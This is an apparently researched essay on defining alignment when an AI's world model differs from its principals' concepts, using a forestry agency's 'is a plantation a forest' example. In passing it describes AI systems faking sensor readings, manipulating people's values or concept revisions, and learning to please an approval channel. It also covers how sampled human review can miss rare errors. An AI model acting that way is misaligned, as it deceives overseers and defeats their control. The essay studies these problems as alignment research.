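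With no limits on φ, every AI meets the definition of alignment. Suppose an AI's goal gives bare land a score of 1 and everything else 0. A φ that translates "bare land" as "forest" and everything else as "no forest" makes this AI perfectly aligned. The same is possible for any goal *v* with scores between 0 and 1. If φ translates each outcome *s* as "forest" with probability *v*(*s*), then *u*∘φ is identical to *v*. The definition can exclude an AI only if people choose φ without regard to the AI's goal. De Blanc's method meets that condition because it uses only the models' predictions, but predictions can't determine what counts as forest when that is partly a value judgement.

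Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, object for a different reason. They consider an agent that weighs many hypotheses about physics, each with its own states, and favours those with short descriptions. If every hypothesis comes with a map to the things the agent values, it already contains a definition of those things, so strange laws about them can be added briefly. Their example is "if all the paperclips are red, the fine-structure constant doubles in value", where the constant sets the strength of electromagnetism. In the language of physics alone, this law would need a long description of a paperclip, so the agent would give it very little weight. With a map that already defines paperclips, the law takes only a few extra words, and the agent may give it far too much weight.

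Wentworth is more optimistic. He thinks a general method for matching two models is probably possible if it can report an error where no match exists, instead of returning a wrong match. "Plantation" would then produce an error, and the AI would have to ask the agency. This seems reasonable for a forestry project with a few odd cases, but it would help less if nearly all of the AI's best plans produced errors.

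### Scoring only what both models contain

The agency could avoid translation by scoring only variables that appear in both models, such as the pixels of satellite images. Engineers can keep the format of an AI's sensor readings the same even as the AI revises its model of physics, so a goal defined on those readings keeps its meaning. De Blanc's robot kept its goal of reaching the right end of the corridor for much the same reason.

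A score for green pixels would favour act *b*, because spruces look green from above and the plantation is the more likely of the two to succeed. The agency could probably reverse this ranking by adding ground photographs that distinguish mixed woodland from rows of spruces, but only if someone had thought of plantations beforehand.

The larger problem, as with AIXI's webcam and the vault's cameras, is that the AI can change the readings without changing the world. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI that has to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors, and could succeed by generating false readings.

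The agency could extend the list of shared variables to natural latents over the readings. This would add variables such as temperature, but only where people could have checked the answer themselves. That may be enough for a system with few options. For example, an AI that can only sort satellite images cannot repaint a hillside to change what the images show, so its owners lose little by judging it on the images.

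### Building a utility function from plain questions

An appendix to Christiano and colleagues' report on eliciting latent knowledge describes what they call *narrow elicitation*, in which people ask the AI only questions that already make sense to them and have an unambiguous answer, such as whether someone is alive. A question such as "How good are the results of this plan?" is far outside its scope.

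Plain questions can still make sense across very different ontologies if they are about *why* things look the way they do. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields and has no variable for lasting objects, and someone asks it whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. The AI should say yes if the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, and no if somebody has swapped in a lookalike.

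Another of their examples involves a disease that people blame on "miasma", or bad air, but that the AI knows is caused by a virus. If ten guests at a party fall ill from the virus, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real produced the pattern that people use the word to explain. If someone poisoned the ten guests one by one instead, the AI should say there was no miasma, even though people might infer it from the illnesses.

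Whether a plantation is a forest isn't a plain question, so the AI doesn't have to answer it. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an AI builds a strawberry from scratch. It may be unclear whether the result is a strawberry, but it clearly didn't grow on a strawberry plant. Similarly, the AI could report that a contractor planted the spruces last spring and that the woodland's trees have reseeded themselves for centuries. The agency might find this more useful than being told whether the plantation is a forest.

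A utility function also has to cover things that people can't yet judge. Christiano and colleagues propose to build one by a chain of delegation. The AI considers many possible futures, and a person uses plain questions to compare the versions of themselves who would exist a day later. If one version has missed a meal and the other has eaten, the person will probably prefer to delegate to the one who ate. The AI then predicts whom that future self, *H*₁, would choose as the next delegate, and continues:

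*H*₁ → *H*₂ → *H*₃ → ...

People can choose someone wiser than their future selves. After many steps, the last delegate should have learned enough to judge the far future, and the AI takes the action this delegate likes best. In the meantime, the AI keeps people safe and their options open. This favours act *a*, because the agency can plant spruces at any time but can't quickly replace an old woodland.

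The proposal assumes that keeping people safe and reasonably happy is fairly easy, even while the AI competes for resources with other AIs, and that people are willing to wait for many of the decisions they care about. Small chances of error can also add up. If each day's delegation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious, unnoticed mistake, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 31%. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already take this risk, since what they do today always shapes who they will be tomorrow.

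Subtle manipulation is a greater worry. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later the person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Asking plain questions along the way would not have revealed anything wrong. The proposed solution is to consider all the advertisements the person could have seen and had no reason to choose between. If only one in a thousand leads to a life of making paperclips, the person's average future self doesn't want paperclips, and the AI should go by the average.

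Averaging fails when normal conditions are rare among the possible ones. If most possible mixtures of gases in the air would slowly drive people mad, the average future self would be mad, and the AI would treat ordinary sanity as the result of manipulation. Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to avoid exposing people to unfamiliar conditions, but they regard this part of the plan as unfinished.

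### Keeping several translations open

Before the twentieth century, doctors defined death as the heart stopping. Franklin and colleagues imagine a police AI that still uses this definition and arrests heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. The definition had worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together. Armstrong, a co-author, uses the term *model splintering* for cases where such features no longer occur together and a concept becomes ambiguous. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

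In Armstrong's formal version, *R* is a reward function for the old model, and *q* assigns each state *s* of a more detailed model to a state of the old one. A new reward function *R*\* is a candidate if, wherever the old model applied,

*R*\*(*s*) = *R*(*q*(*s*))

Usually many functions satisfy this. Suppose the agency has only labelled old woodland as forest and bare land as not forest. "Land with trees", "land with trees of many ages" and "land with trees that nobody planted" all fit every label, but they classify the plantation differently. A cautious AI keeps all three and treats the difference as a reason to slow down or ask. If it has to act at once, it can choose the act whose lowest score is highest. That is act *a*, because act *b* scores zero under two of the three.

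AI systems have already made the kind of mistake this method tries to prevent. Franklin and colleagues mention a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in medical images but was detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always on the right during training. When researchers moved it elsewhere, AI players tended to ignore it and run to the right. A player that had kept both "reach the coin" and "go right" as possible goals would at least have had a basis for acting cautiously.

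The method depends heavily on which candidates are on the list. If the list includes every function that fits the labels, one of them gives 0 to everything new, so the cautious AI will never do anything new. A short list may leave out the right candidate. Armstrong limits the list to "natural" extensions, but his definition of "natural" leaves a lot to judgement. People also make exceptions that look unnatural. For example, an agency might exclude plantations in general but count one grove that a village planted as a war memorial.

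Some concepts have more than one legitimate successor. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of temperature. The everyday idea of hot and cold led both to the physicist's definition, in terms of energy and entropy, and to the neuroscientist's account of how warm a person feels. If someone asked an AI to keep an office at a pleasant temperature, no further evidence about the word would tell it whether to heat the air or give the staff a drug that made them feel warm. Most people would choose the heating, but that would be a preference rather than a discovery about what the word means.

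Armstrong replies that an AI needs only to handle the next change, not to have concepts that work in every possible universe. It can ask people for help when that change comes. This is the method's main appeal, since the agency could settle the status of plantations without deciding about every possible forest.

*Value generalisation theory of change* makes a stronger argument for this line of work. It holds that most alignment failures are failures to extend values to new situations, and that nobody can divide alignment into simpler problems without solving this one. If so, narrow elicitation can't avoid this problem either, because the AI would still have to extend "safe" and "healthy" to situations nobody had labelled.

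### One set of inputs for every agent

Kosoy and Appel want all agents' utility functions to take the same inputs, whatever physics the agents believe in. They propose assigning value to the computations the physical world carries out rather than to physical things. Each hypothesis can describe physics with its own states. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* then determines which computations would be running if the hypothesis were true, and the utility function depends only on those computations.

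Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, explains the idea with simple sums. Let Γ be a set of answer sheets, each giving one conceivable result for every computation that matters, and let α be the answer sheets that are consistent with everything that has physically happened. A computation has taken place if all the sheets in α agree on its result. If someone has worked out 7 × 9 on a calculator, every sheet in α gives 63. If nothing in the universe has ever depended on the answer, α also contains sheets that give 16 or 42. The utility function applies to pairs

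(γ, α), where γ is in α

and γ is the sheet with the correct answers. All such agents have utility functions on the same set of pairs, so Ogren can define two agents as having the same goal if their functions are identical. In most other frameworks, an agent's goal depends on its own actions and observations, which makes even this definition difficult.

To apply the theory to the forest, someone has to specify which computations make up a forest. Kosoy and Appel suggest that for diamonds, these would be simulations of the physics that people used to define "diamond". A similar specification for forests could settle whether plantations are forests, but whoever wrote it would already have decided what counts as a forest. The common set of inputs lets two agents have exactly the same goal, but it doesn't show what the agency's goal is.

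The theory also has odd consequences for a conservation agency. A computation's location matters only if it affects other computations, so a sufficiently exact simulation of the woodland in a data centre would be as valuable as the woodland. A second, identical woodland would add nothing, because α only represents whether a computation has occurred, not how often. This is more plausible for minds than for trees, since many people would accept that a mind could in principle run on a computer.

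The original version of the theory had a more serious limitation. The theory is called "infra-Bayesian" after a type of decision theory in which an agent considers a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. In the original version, that set always included the possibility that every computation was running. An agent could therefore gain nothing by preventing a computation it disliked, such as a mind in pain, because the worst case included it anyway. Ogren's version removes this limitation with a new bridge transform, which starts from the possibilities that involve as few computations as the physics allows.

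Kosoy and Appel developed the theory mainly to stop agents from giving their own sensors a special place in the laws of physics. It also gives agents comparable goals, which Ogren takes as a sign that it captures something deeper. The practical side is less advanced. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) outlines "Physicalist Superimitation", a hypothetical method by which an AI would use the theory to learn its user's values and act on them. According to a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the programme still has more problems ready for work than researchers to work on them.

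### Letting people revise their own concepts

The last option is to call an AI aligned if it treats a new case as the principal would after revising their concepts in a way they endorse. People often revise their concepts. Franklin and colleagues point out that much of a parliament's legal work is clarifying concepts when new situations arise, and that dictionaries regularly change their definitions. Demski favours this approach because he thinks people have preferences about how to resolve a mismatch, so researchers shouldn't impose a formula.

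The definition does not immediately settle whether either act is aligned. The agency might visit some plantations, learn how few birds nest in them and replace "forest" with two categories. Until then, the AI should avoid anything that would make the agency's decision pointless, which again favours keeping the woodland.

It is hard to specify which revisions people really endorse. An agency that first visits a plantation on a fine spring day may reach a different conclusion from one that first surveys its beetles, and either may be happy with the result. An AI that controlled the order of these steps could therefore choose the conclusion. Asking people afterwards whether they endorse the change isn't a good test, because someone whose values had been changed to favor paperclips would also say yes.

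Christiano and colleagues suggest having people in one possible future evaluate another, which removes an AI's incentive to improve its score by making people easier to please. For instance, officials who had not been on the spring visit could review the new categories. However, the reviewers may have different values from the people they are judging.

### When nobody is there to ask

Definitions that rely on what a person *would* accept face a regress, because "what the person would accept" is itself a concept that an AI with an unfamiliar ontology may not represent the way people do. While the person is available to answer, the AI only has to predict their actual response, and that response corrects its mistakes. When nobody is available, the AI has to rely on its own model's representation of the person.

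In a debate about whether AIs will share human concepts, one commenter imagined an AI that models everything as quantum fields and learns to predict a philosopher's remarks. The AI might predict them perfectly by tracking the sound waves in one part of a room, or the memory of the computer that stores the philosopher's works, without any variable for the philosopher. When the philosopher leaves the room, the sound waves there no longer express any moral views. The AI still has a precise function to maximise, but doing so would probably lead to nothing the philosopher would want.

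An agency could run into the same problem if it trained an AI on decisions its head ranger gave by radio. The AI might learn to do what the ranger would approve of, or whatever would produce a "yes" on that radio channel. These are the same while the ranger is on duty. The agency could try to correct this by telling the AI to extend the ranger's judgement as the ranger would endorse, but "would endorse" is one more phrase that the AI has to represent. This objection applies to policy alignment and endorsed revision, and also to the chain of delegation, because the AI has to predict what *H*₁ would say.

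Another commenter thought the danger was exaggerated. To predict a philosopher's books from quantum fields, the AI would have to extract the philosopher's opinions from the fields repeatedly, so training would test this ability thoroughly. A failure would then be an ordinary failure to generalise, which researchers may learn to prevent. The first commenter replied that an experimenter can't reproduce the situation that matters, in which all experimenters are absent. Even if researchers hid a ranger's answers from the AI and compared them with its predictions later, the ranger would still exist, and the AI could still be tracking the radio.

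The best reply is that the regress matters much less while people oversee the system. If the AI has to ask before it plants anything, it acts on the agency's real answer about plantations instead of its own idea of that answer, so a poor idea does little harm. The second commenter thought it should be possible to always have someone present. The first doubted this, because nobody could check every output of a product like ChatGPT before users received it.

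Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and the agency's staff review 100 of them at random. If one decision in 20 is wrong, they will almost certainly find an error on the first day. If one in 10,000 is wrong, they will find one about every 100 days, after the AI has made about 99 others that nobody reviewed. Sampling works well against common errors, but a single rare error could destroy the woodland. Reviewing every decision that the agency can't reverse would make more sense, though someone would have to define "can't reverse" in terms that the AI represents correctly. People also have to understand what they review, or their approval becomes one more reading that the AI can manipulate.

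Christiano and colleagues reduce the problem by requiring less of the AI's model of people. The AI has to know that distant generations will be unhappy if they end up without power, but it doesn't have to predict what they will value. It can leave the rest for them to decide when they exist. The AI would still need the right concepts of being safe and having power, but these are far fewer than all the concepts that people value.

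| Definition | What it needs | What it gives up | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal's own beliefs (policy alignment) | A good model of the principal's beliefs and values, and descriptions of actions that the principal can understand | Benefits that the principal has no reason to trust the AI to deliver | When the description misleads the principal, or the AI misrepresents the principal |
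| Relative to a translation map | A φ that people choose without regard to the AI's goal | A single answer to whether an AI is aligned | With no limits on φ, every AI passes |
| Shared variables only | Sensor readings or other variables that both models contain | Anything people value but can't observe | When the AI can alter the readings |
| Plain questions and delegation | Honest answers to unambiguous questions, and time for people to learn | Direct judgements about the far future | When manipulation leaves no trace that people would recognise |
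| Several translations and caution | A list of reasonable ways to extend each concept | Opportunities that look bad under any extension on the list | When the list omits the right extension, or is so long that it blocks everything new |
| Computations as the common inputs | A specification of each valued thing as a computation | Any difference between a thing and an exact simulation of it | When nobody can write the specification |
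| Revisions that people endorse | People with the time and independence to reconsider their concepts | A definite answer before they have done so | When the AI steers the revision, or has to guess its result |
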